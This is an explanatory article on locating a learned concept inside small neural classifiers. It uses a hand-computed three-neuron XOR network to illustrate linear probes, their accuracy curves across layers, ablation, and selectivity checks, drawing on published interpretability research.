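# Locating a learned concept in a small neural classifier, layer by layer and neuron by neuron

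## What it means to find where a network makes its decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. To train one, a person supplies examples with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the constants until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as "contains a cat" and "contains no cat". The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that the intermediate layers are called "hidden layers" because the training data don't include desired outputs for them, so the algorithm can use them in any way that gets the final answer right.

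A classifier can therefore be accurate while nobody knows how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the insides of trained networks to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept they have in mind and look for the parts that correspond to it. The search for a small classifier's decision begins with the concept-based approach, because the investigator already knows which pattern the network learned to detect. It usually ends as reverse engineering, and a network with three hidden neurons is enough to show why.

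### Neurons, layers and scores

In a neural network, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, works through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.87, so with a ReLU the activation is also 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

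Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations form a vector that is the input to the next layer. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU between layers, a network of any depth could do no more than a single layer.

The last layer of a classifier usually produces one score per class, called a logit. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe logits as unnormalised probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, called the logit difference. If d is the score for class 1 minus the score for class 0, the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^−d), so scores of 3 for class 1 and 1 for class 0 give the same probability, 88 per cent, as scores of 12 and 10. The logit difference is a finer measure than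 the class label because it can change a lot before the label changes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" broadly, for any distinct unit of information that recurs across inputs, including units people have no word for. For a pattern detector, we can define a concept more narrowly as a property of the input that is either present or absent, such as "exactly one switch is on". As Barez and colleagues point out, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, and a concept sometimes lies along a direction rather than in one neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, treated as one quantity.

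### A network to compute by hand

Take two switches, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The pattern to detect is "exactly one is on", which logicians call exclusive or, XOR for short. It is a classic test case because a single neuron cannot handle it; Stanford's slides credit the proof to Minsky and Papert in 1969. For a plain weighted sum with a threshold, the reason fits in a few lines. Any weighted sum f, with or without a bias, satisfies

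f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).

To detect the pattern, both terms on the right would have to be above the threshold and neither term on the left could be, but then the two sides would not be equal. The best linear fit to the four cases is therefore useless. *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives the least-squares solution, which has weights of zero and a constant of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 for every setting of the switches.

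A hidden layer removes the obstacle. The example network has three hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3
- class = 1 if the output exceeds 0.25, otherwise 0

Neuron h1 counts the switches that are on. h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the count, minus 2 when both switches are on. Apart from h3 and the threshold, this is the textbook's solution. Two switches allow four inputs, so the network's whole behaviour fits in a table.

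| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | output | class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network classifies all four inputs correctly. Its single output, minus the 0.25 threshold at which the class switches, serves as a logit difference. Any threshold from 0 up to just under 1 would classify these four inputs identically. The exact value matters only when an investigator alters activations and gets outputs that no real input produces.

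Unlike the other neurons, h3 has no effect on the output. It copies x1 faithfully, but the output layer multiplies the copy by zero. A designer would delete such a neuron, but training can leave it in place. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can contain "leftover" information that no later step uses, and h3's copy of x1 is an example.

### Decodable, computed, used

Asking where a network makes its decision can mean asking where the concept can be decoded, where the network computes it, or where the network uses it. Even in this tiny network, these three questions have different answers.

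A concept is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations alone. The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on one layer while the network stays frozen. By the argument above, no linear probe can decode XOR from the two inputs, but one can decode it from the hidden layer, because h1 − 2·h2 equals 1 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe can't decode XOR from either neuron alone. Across the table, h1 is 0, 1, 1, 2, which puts the cases with the pattern between the cases without it, and h2 is 0 on three of the four inputs, including both with the pattern and one without it.

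The hidden layer contains no information about the switches that the inputs did not already contain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) makes the general point that information never increases as it passes through a network, yet deeper layers suit linear classifiers better. With h1 and h2 alone, the hidden layer would hold less information than the inputs, since (0,1) and (1,0) both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The hidden layer does, however, arrange the information better for a linear probe. Whether a concept can be decoded therefore depends on the probe as well as the layer, and a probe with its own hidden layer could extract XOR directly from the switches.

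To ask where a concept is computed is to ask for the steps that produce it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of small networks trained on XOR, demands an answer in two parts: which algorithm the network runs, and where in the network its steps are. In the example one can be exact about this. Before the ReLU, the sums for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1, 2 in h1, then −1, 0, 0, 1 in h2, and 0, 0, 1, 1 in h3. Of these twelve numbers the ReLU changes one, the −1 in h2 when both switches are off. Without that change the output would be

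(x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2,

which is a plain weighted sum again, and the network would put (0,0) in class 1. All the nonlinearity that XOR requires comes from one neuron on one input. It would still be wrong to conclude that h2 computes XOR. It computes "both are on", and the subtraction in the output layer does the rest. Someone who answers "in the hidden layer" and someone who answers "in the output layer" each have half of it, and the steps are a better answer than either.

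Finally, a network uses information if altering that information inside the network changes the output. When both switches are on, setting h2 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2 and flips the class. Setting h3 to 0, 1 or 1,000 has no effect. Replacing an activation with a fixed or resampled value is called ablation, and replacing it with its value from a run on a different input is called activation patching.

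The neuron h3 shows that these questions can have very different answers. A probe on the hidden layer can predict "x1 is on" without error because h3, unlike the other hidden neurons, distinguishes (1,0) from (0,1). But the output does not depend on h3. Flipping x1 at the input still flips the class every time, through h1 and h2. Anyone claiming that the network uses x1 therefore has to specify where, since this is true of the input but not of h3. The final score is 1 for both (1,0) and (0,1), so it doesn't show which switch was on. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studies this kind of loss in far larger models, examining how much information from the hidden layers survives in the logits, which ultimately determine the decision.

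The most common mistake is to assume that a network uses whatever can be decoded from its activations, and the reviews of the field all agree on this. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and would use them only to generate hypotheses. Barez and colleagues add the less familiar warning that an investigator may find where a behaviour is most decodable, or where an intervention has the largest effect, and still not know how the network computes it. For example, ablating the neuron h2 breaks the classifier, but no one could tell from that alone that h2 stands for "both are on", or that the output layer subtracts it twice from a count.

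### Why investigators study small networks

Nobody can write down the correct rule for everything a large language model does, so it is hard to show that an explanation of how it works is wrong. With a small classifier, the labelling rule is available because either the researcher wrote it or someone else did and will reveal it once the investigators have committed to an answer.

It is sometimes also possible to run every input. With B on-off inputs there are 2^B combinations, so 4 for two switches, 1,024 for ten and a little over a million for twenty. The complete list with its outputs is the truth table. If the (1,1) row is missing from the example, "exactly one is on" becomes indistinguishable from "at least one is on". A network consisting of h1 alone, with the same threshold, would then pass every test, and a probe for one concept would score exactly the same as a probe for the other.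 Similar problems can arise beyond toy examples. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) points to growing evidence that trained networks can fit their data, or exploit statistical shortcuts, without recovering the underlying rule.

However, different mechanisms can implement the same rule. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports six qualitatively distinct solutions to XOR among 296 trained networks, each with two hidden ReLU neurons. The example above is one of several ways to produce the same table, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would rarely find such clean whole numbers. Knowing the rule lets an investigator check the network's answers, but it is not enough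 to confirm an explanation of how the network produces them.

The best test of an explanation is a network whose mechanism someone fixed in advance. Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafted networks among the ways to validate an explanation, and cite a case in which researchers ran an automated tool on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm, to see whether the tool would find the right components. Ghoukasian and Kratsios build such networks systematically. Their procedure infers a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples, then compiles it into a ReLU network that computes exactly that circuit. They do not claim a meaning for every neuron, since one gate can take a small group of neurons. Researchers can still use brute force on a network that comes from ordinary training if it is small. The XOR study *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* enumerates every possible subset of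 neurons and connections and runs each one as a separate network.

Findings from a network this small may not fully carry over to large models. Sharkey and colleagues see a risk that work on toy models will favor methods that fail in more realistic settings. One reason to expect some failures is that in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, Barez and colleagues report that many components can hold the same information at once, whereas the XOR network has no spare copy of h2. A wrong answer on a network with three hidden neurons is a good reason to distrust a method on larger networks, but a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the method will work on them.

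Work on a small classifier starts with simple measurements and moves to more demanding ones. An investigator trains a linear probe on each layer to see where the concept becomes decodable, then checks whether the probe's score reflects the network or only the probe's own capacity to fit. Attribution and ablation narrow the search from layers to neurons. Interventions such as activation patching test whether the network uses what the probes found. Finally, the investigator asks whether the explanation is complete and whether a different one would fit the same network equally well.

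## Measuring the concept at every layer with linear probes

To find where a concept becomes decodable, an investigator trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations and plots the probes' accuracy against depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced the method. Fitting the probes is easier than deciding what they should predict and on which inputs, and interpreting the shape of the curve is the hardest step.

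### Choosing the label

When the probes' label is the true class, the curve shows which layers the correct answer can be decoded from, and when the label is the network's own output, it shows the same for the network's decision, including its mistakes. The two labels differ only on inputs the network gets wrong, so the choice barely changes the curve for an accurate classifier, but it matters a lot to someone studying the errors. An investigator can also probe for an intermediate concept, such as "both switches are on" in the XOR network, to test a guess about how the network reaches its answer.

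Probes can miss a real difference between two networks if they are trained on the wrong labels. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) trained two copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. LeNet(A) started from the weights of a network that had already learned to recognise the ten digits, and LeNet(B) started from random weights. The two networks' outputs differed little, and probes for even and odd gave nearly identical curves. But probes trained to identify the digit showed a clear gap, with the digits easier to separate in LeNet(A).

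So two networks can behave alike, have the same even/odd curve and still arrange their inputs quite differently. The digit probes don't prove that LeNet(A) identifies the digit first and then classifies it as even or odd, because its layers may keep the digits apart only as a result of the earlier training. Vu and colleagues also point out that, in practice, an investigator normally has no labels for the network's mechanism. The experimenters had the digit labels here only because they knew how LeNet(A) had started out.

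### Building the inputs

Half of the inputs should have the concept and half should lack it. Otherwise, a probe can score well without detecting the concept. For example, "both switches are on" is true of one input in four, so a probe that always outputs "no" is right 75 per cent of the time.

Ideally, the two halves of a probe's training data differ only in the concept, because training will give weight to anything that separates them. This is difficult to arrange with natural data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, used pairs of sentences for toxicity, one toxic and one with the toxicity removed, so that both halves cover the same topics. Yet the two internal features that account for most of the toxicity score respond to insults about a person's intelligence and to swear words and slurs. The pairs hold the topic constant but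 not the vocabulary, so a probe could classify many of the sentences correctly with something close to a list of bad words. For "reasoning", the same study contrasted multi-step questions from one dataset with single-fact questions from another. One feature appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and none of the single-fact prompts, but it responds to either/or phrasing such as "formal or casual", so a probe that relied on it would be detecting a style of question.

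Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) met the same problem with images in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. One of their concepts was "high-low frequency", meaning that a finely detailed region borders a smooth one, like pomegranate seeds on a plain background. They first contrasted such images with random ones. Because a probe might succeed at this just by detecting boundaries, they ran a separate test against ordinary object boundaries.

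This is much easier in a classifier whose input is a few on-off switches, because the investigator can list every possible input and check for giveaways. In the XOR network, each switch is on in half of the inputs with the pattern and half of those without it, so neither switch alone helps a probe.

The number of test inputs also limits what a curve can show. Konz and colleagues tested their probes for another concept, "snakes", on 170 images, but their high-low frequency probes on only 20. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 170 images and about 7 with 20. With only 20 images, a difference of one image between two layers is noise.

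### Fitting and scoring the probe

The investigator runs every input through the frozen network once and saves each layer's activations, counting the raw input as layer 0. This avoids recomputing them on each of the many passes needed to train the probes. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk.

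For a concept that is present or absent, the usual probe is a logistic regression. Let h be the layer's activation vector, w the probe's weights (one per neuron) and b its bias. The probe's probability that the concept is present is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. The weights w define a direction in the layer. Training chooses w and b to minimise the loss

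L = −(1/N) Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over N training inputs, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The part with the sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term, the regularisation, is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. For more than two classes the probe has one set of weights per class, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, which is the version that Alain and Bengio used. Either way the loss is convex: it has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so a poor score is not the fault of an unlucky start.

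The penalty is needed in the XOR network because the probe's weights would otherwise never settle. In the hidden layer, the weights (c, −2c, 0) with bias −c/2 classify all four inputs correctly for any positive c, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as c grows, from 0.47 at c = 1 to 0.007 at c = 10. On noisy data, large weights also let a probe fit chance patterns in the training set. The investigator picks λ by the score on a validation set, then measures accuracy on test inputs not used in the fitting. Alain and Bengio used another guard against overfitting in their experiment on handwritten digits. They stopped the probe's training early, using a validation set of 10,000 images to decide when. With two switches, there are only four possible inputs, so none are left to hold out and no held-out test is needed.

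Comparing layers is harder when they differ in size, because a wider layer gives the probe more weights to fit. In Inception v3, another image classifier, some layers have hundreds of thousands of activations. Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations from its layer. This was a quarter of the activations in a layer of 4,000 but only about one in 400 in a layer of 426,320, and they admitted there was no simple fair solution. Probes on small classifiers rarely need this kind of sampling.

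### The XOR network, layer by layer

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best possible linear probe for three concepts at four points in the XOR network. The column "sums" refers to the hidden neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU.

| concept | inputs | sums | hidden layer | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one is on | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| x1 is on | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
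| both are on | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

On the inputs, a linear probe for "exactly one is on" can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. The rule x1 + x2 > 0.5 is wrong only about (1,1), and three other rules do equally well, each failing on a different input. A probe on the sums does no better. The ReLU changes only one number, but that raises the best score from 75 to 100 per cent.

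Logistic regression would not find any of the 75 per cent rules. Flipping both switches leaves the class unchanged, so for every probe with weights w, a probe with weights −w has the same loss. Because the loss is convex, averaging the two gives a probe with zero weights and a loss that is no higher. The fitted probe therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to every input and performs at chance. A measured curve for this network would start at 50 per cent, even though a linear rule can reach 75.

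At the output, accuracy for "x1 is on" drops to chance, because (0,1) and (1,0) both give 1, while (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0. The probe for "both are on" scores 75 per cent, the same as always answering "no".

### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

In the first row of the table the hidden layer beats the inputs, although no layer can add information about the class. The formal reason is that the network computes each layer from the one before it and from nothing else, so the label, the input and the layer form a chain, label → input → layer. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

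I(label; layer) ≤ I(label; input),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

In the XOR network, the class carries one bit of information, and the two switches together determine it completely. The neuron h1 also determines it alone, since h1 is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 or 2 when it is absent. The neuron h2 holds only 0.31 bits about the class, and h3 holds none. Yet the best linear probe scores 75 per cent on either h1 or h2 alone. Accuracy measures how well a weighted sum with a threshold can extract the information, not how much information there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person could not readily use it to recognise the lion.

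Their experiments show the same thing in trained networks. The first network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put probes on both sides of every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, the probes' test error fell at every step but one. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error was 99 per cent at the input, 94 per cent after the first block, 57 per cent after the twelfth and 31 per cent after the sixteenth and last. This steady fall surprised Alain and Bengio, because training requires linear separability only at the final layer. A fall in probe error alone is weak evidence of learning, since in the MNIST network it fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before any training. Researchers therefore compare trained networks with untrained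 ones.

### Jumps

When accuracy jumps between two neighbouring measurements, the step between them is the one to examine. A step that only computes weighted sums can't make the concept more linearly separable, because any linear probe on those sums is also a weighted sum of the earlier activations, so an equally good probe already existed before the step. Only a nonlinear step can improve separability, so it is worth probing both before and after each one.

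Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, make this precise. Their work continues a line of studies on how classes separate from layer to layer, which includes He and Su's *A law of data separation in deep learning* (2023). For a target class A and the remaining inputs B, they draw a flat boundary with every member of A on one side and as few members of B as possible on the same side. If m members of B are still there, the measure is

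s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|,

where |A| is the number of inputs in A. It equals 1 when the boundary separates the classes completely. For the XOR inputs, with A the two cases that have the pattern, any boundary that keeps both of them on one side also admits (0,0) or (1,1), so s is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The order of the classes matters. On the neuron h1 alone, s is 0.5 with the pattern as the target. With its absence as the target it is 0, because a boundary that keeps 0 and 2 together must also take in both of the 1s.

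Wei and colleagues prove that s stays the same under any injective affine map, which is a layer of weighted sums and biases that never gives two different inputs the same result. The hidden sums of the XOR network are such a map because h3 gives (0,1) and (1,0) different values. So s is 0.5 on both the inputs and the sums, and it rises to 1 after the ReLU. An activation function can also lower s by mixing inputs that were separate before, and Wei and colleagues spend much of the paper working out conditions under which it is certain to raise s.

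One of their constructions shows how the gain arises. One neuron receives a weighted sum g and another receives −g. The two values add up to zero before the activation function but to the absolute value of g after a ReLU, so the layer has in effect folded the data along the line g = 0. With g = x1 + x2 − 1, the absolute value is 1 when the pattern is absent and 0 when it is present, so the fold solves XOR, though differently from the example network.

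They also tested a vision transformer trained on small photographs in 200 classes, counting the classes they could prove completely separable from all the rest. After 20 passes through the training data, the count in the first block was 6 before the activation function and 177 after it. From the third block on, it was 177 both before and after. Nearly all of the proven gain came from the first nonlinear step. These counts are for the training images, so they are weak evidence about new ones. The search can also miss boundaries that exist, so 6 is a minimum and the true increase may be smaller.

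Results from probes fitted to limited data can differ slightly from the theory. In the trained MNIST network, the error also fell across convolutions, which are weighted sums and so can't create new linear separability. More likely, the convolutions rearranged the activations so that a good probe was easier to learn from the available examples. The error rose slightly at only one step, the weighted sums entering the first fully connected layer. Weighted sums can lose separability if they merge distinct inputs.

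### Gradual rises

A smooth curve like ResNet-50's could mean that each block slightly improves the representation of every input, or it could equally be an average over inputs whose classes become decodable suddenly at different depths. To distinguish between these cases, the investigator has to follow single inputs through the network.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, probed several small image classifiers layer by layer. They used nearest-neighbour probes rather than linear ones. Each probe classifies an input by a vote among the 30 training inputs with the most similar activations at that layer. They compared the probe's class with the network's final class, whether or not the final class was correct. An input's "prediction depth" is the first layer from which the two classes match at that layer and every later one. If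 they match at every layer, the depth is 0.

The depths varied widely within a single network. Clear, typical pictures often had low depths, and confusing or mislabelled ones had high depths. The average was lowest for a dataset of clothing items and highest for photographs in 100 classes. Baldock and colleagues then trained 250 networks on different random portions of the same data. Nearly all of them gave an unseen input of low depth the same class, even when that class was wrong, but the class given to an input of high depth often depended on the random seed and the training examples. Inputs with higher depths also tended to have a smaller gap between the highest and second-highest logits, with a correlation of −0.70 in one of the networks. So a gradual rise can hide large differences between inputs, and an investigator who wants a clean case to study should probably start with inputs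 of low depth.

Prediction depth depends on an arbitrary choice of probe. In the XOR network, if the probe on the inputs is the rule x1 + x2 > 0.5, three cases have a prediction depth of 0 and (1,1) is not classified correctly until the hidden layer. With one of the other rules that are 75 per cent accurate, (0,0) would be the difficult case instead. Nothing in the network makes either result better than the other.

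### Plateaus

When probe accuracy levels off near the network's final accuracy, the later layers seem to do nothing. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found such plateaus in every image classifier they tested. They call the plateau the tunnel and define its start as the first layer where a probe reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tunnel began at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network, layer 7 of the 19-layer VGG-19 and layer 20 of the 34-layer ResNet-34. Adding layers to the fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel.

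The layer where the tunnel begins depends on the threshold, and in some networks the effect is large. Raising the threshold from 95 to 98 per cent leaves the start at layer 7 in VGG-19 but moves it from layer 20 to layer 29 in ResNet-34. Anyone who reports "the layer where the concept appears" should give the threshold and preferably show the whole curve.

The later layers also contribute to the network's performance, which dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights in VGG-19 to their values before training. A probe at layer 7 has its own readout, fitted to that layer, but the network has only one readout, at the end, so the layers in between have to put the classes in a form that suits it. In the XOR network, probe accuracy also plateaus from the hidden layer to the output, but without the output layer's subtraction the network would give the wrong class for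 (1,1).

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes among inputs the probe already classifies correctly. Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, images of the same class moved closer together while the centres of the classes moved apart. The number of directions with appreciable variation in the activations fell to about ten, the number of classes. Once accuracy has levelled off, the probe's cross-entropy on test inputs is better to plot, because it can keep falling as the classes separate further.

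If probe accuracy stays poor over several consecutive layers, the network may have a fault. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a bad network for MNIST, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 neurons each, which is far too deep to train in the ordinary way. After they added one long connection that bypassed the first half, the network trained and its loss looked normal. But probes on the first half found no useful signal. The weights there were not zero, but the network had learned to classify using only the second half.

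### Falls

Probe accuracy falls when later layers discard a concept, or at least stop keeping it in a form that a linear probe can extract. This happens to "x1 is on" at the output of the XOR network. Konz and colleagues found a less artificial case in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The accuracy of their "snakes" probes rose with depth through the last layer. The accuracy of their probes for high-low frequency, the transition from fine to smooth texture, peaked in the middle of the network and then declined. This is plausible for a visual cue that later layers combine into objects, although the exact shape of the curve is uncertain with only 20 test images. The two concepts probably differ because "snakes" is a group of 17 classes in the training labels, so training rewarded keeping snakes separable up to the last layer, with no such reward for preserving the texture transition.

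Concepts that don't help with the task fade in the tunnel in the same way. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on networks that had learned CIFAR-10, using ten object classes from another dataset. In most cases, these probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel and grew less accurate after it, while accuracy on the original classes stayed level. Someone who looks for an intermediate concept only in the final layers may therefore miss it.

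A fall in accuracy on the true class is more troubling, because it means later layers turn right answers into wrong ones. Baldock and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by giving 40 per cent of the training images random labels. For the mislabelled images, the probes' agreement with the correct class rose with depth and then fell, while agreement with the random label rose in the later layers, which had memorised the false labels.

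Even without false labels, a correct answer can be decodable halfway through a network but absent from its output. The same study picked out 100 images that had low prediction depths when they were in the training set and high ones when they were not. The full network, a ResNet-18, classified 25 per cent of them correctly, while the probe at layer 4 classified 98 per cent correctly. These percentages apply only to images selected for this difference in prediction depth, and Baldock and colleagues do not recommend truncating networks.

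### The same measurement in a language model

Palit and colleagues applied layer-by-layer probes to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so a concept that one layer adds tends to remain decodable in later ones. High accuracy at a layer may only mean that an earlier layer added the concept. Among the layers with accuracy close to the peak, Palit and colleagues therefore looked for the one where the concept's score rises most steeply. Their probes were simpler than logistic regression. Each probe's direction was the average activation vector of the inputs with the concept minus the average of those without it.

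The score rose most steeply at layer 22 for toxicity (probe accuracy 90.0 per cent), layer 21 for sentiment (80.1 per cent), layer 15 for reasoning (87.6 per cent) and layer 14 for truthfulness (88.2 per cent). Toxicity was nevertheless decodable from the early layers, and the insult and swear-word features that account for most of its score are in the first layer. Toxicity therefore emerges early if judged by probe accuracy, but late if judged by growth in the score. Score growth can be misleading, because a layer that only made all activations larger would also raise the score.

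In a small classifier, the concept is usually the class the network has to output, whereas Gemma's task was to predict the next word and the experimenters chose the four concepts. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the choice of the next word, the score fell from 103 to 41 and the predicted word never changed, so that part of the model's representation of toxicity had no effect on what it wrote next.

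The criterion of steepest rise also selects a layer even when there is little to find. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, it placed truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe was right 55.2 per cent of the time on balanced classes.

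## Checking what a probe's score shows

A linear probe can predict a concept perfectly from a layer that has no special connection to it. The layer may have so many neurons that a probe could fit any labels. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, or it may respond to another property that usually accompanies the concept. The concept may also have been easy to predict from the raw input, so that the network's layers added nothing. Each possibility has its own check, and for the XOR network most of the checks can be done by counting.

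### Too many neurons for the number of examples

Each of the four settings of the switches can have the label 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to label them. On the raw inputs, a linear probe can fit 14 of these labellings, all except XOR and its opposite, "both switches are in the same position". On h1 and h2 it can fit only 8, because (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same activations and so always get the same label. On all three hidden neurons it can fit all 16. For any four target values, one per setting, the probe

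t00 + (t01 − t00)·h1 + (t00 + t11 − t01 − t10)·h2 + (t10 − t01)·h3

outputs exactly those values, where t01 is the target for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and so on. With XOR's targets (0, 1, 1, 0) it becomes h1 − 2·h2, the network's own output. But a probe would also have scored 100 per cent if someone had picked the labels by tossing a coin. The perfect score on the hidden layer is therefore no evidence about XOR in particular.

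There is a general limit. According to *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), a linear classifier on n neurons can fit at most

2·[C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

labellings of m inputs, where C(m−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m−1. Four inputs give 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 with two neurons and 2·(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 with three. The count is lower when the inputs are not in "general position", as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. That is why h1 and h2, where two of the four inputs coincide, allow 8 labellings rather than 14.

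*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives a rule of thumb. A linear classifier can fit every labelling if there are no more inputs than weights, and half of the labellings if there are twice as many inputs as weights. A probe on ten neurons has eleven weights, counting the bias, so it can fit every labelling of 11 inputs and half of the labellings of 22. It can fit only about 3 in 10,000 of the labellings of 44 inputs.

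Probes on image classifiers often have far fewer training images than activations, so they can fit any labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building". Each probe had 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and the layer had far more than 100 activations. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training images, as the counting rule predicts for any labels. The probes averaged 81 per cent on new images.

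The usual check is to test the probe on held-out inputs, which is possible even when a small classifier's complete truth table is available. With ten switches, for example, a researcher could train the probe on 700 of the 1,024 settings and test it on the other 324.

### A probe that learns the task itself

A probe can score well on new inputs by memorisation if they closely resemble the inputs it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this in ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from these vectors with about 97 per cent accuracy. But a probe could label many words correctly just by memorising, for example, that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the vectors contained no grammatical information.

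Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with its own hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Judged by accuracy on the real task alone, the two probes were about equally good. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular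 way to limit probes, lowered selectivity slightly.

In the XOR network, each setting of the switches can take the place of a word, and there are only 16 ways to label the settings, few enough to try them all. The table compares the best linear probe's accuracy on XOR with its average accuracy over all 16 labellings.

| layer | labellings it can fit | accuracy on XOR (%) | average accuracy (%) | selectivity (points) |
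|---|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | 14 | 75 | 96.9 | −21.9 |
| sums before the ReLU | 14 | 75 | 96.9 | −21.9 |
| h1 and h2 | 8 | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| h1, h2 and h3 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Adding h3 keeps the probe's accuracy on XOR at 100 per cent but reduces its selectivity to zero. A perfect score on h1 and h2 alone is better evidence, because a probe on those two would have failed on half of all labellings. Zero selectivity does not mean that the concept is absent. Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe exploited.

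Outside language, the investigator has to decide what the random labels should depend on. If every image gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns from the old images can carry over to new ones. The labels should depend on whatever shortcut the investigator suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that position could not help distinguish successes from failures. In the main analysis, all 50 probes beat the shuffled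 control.

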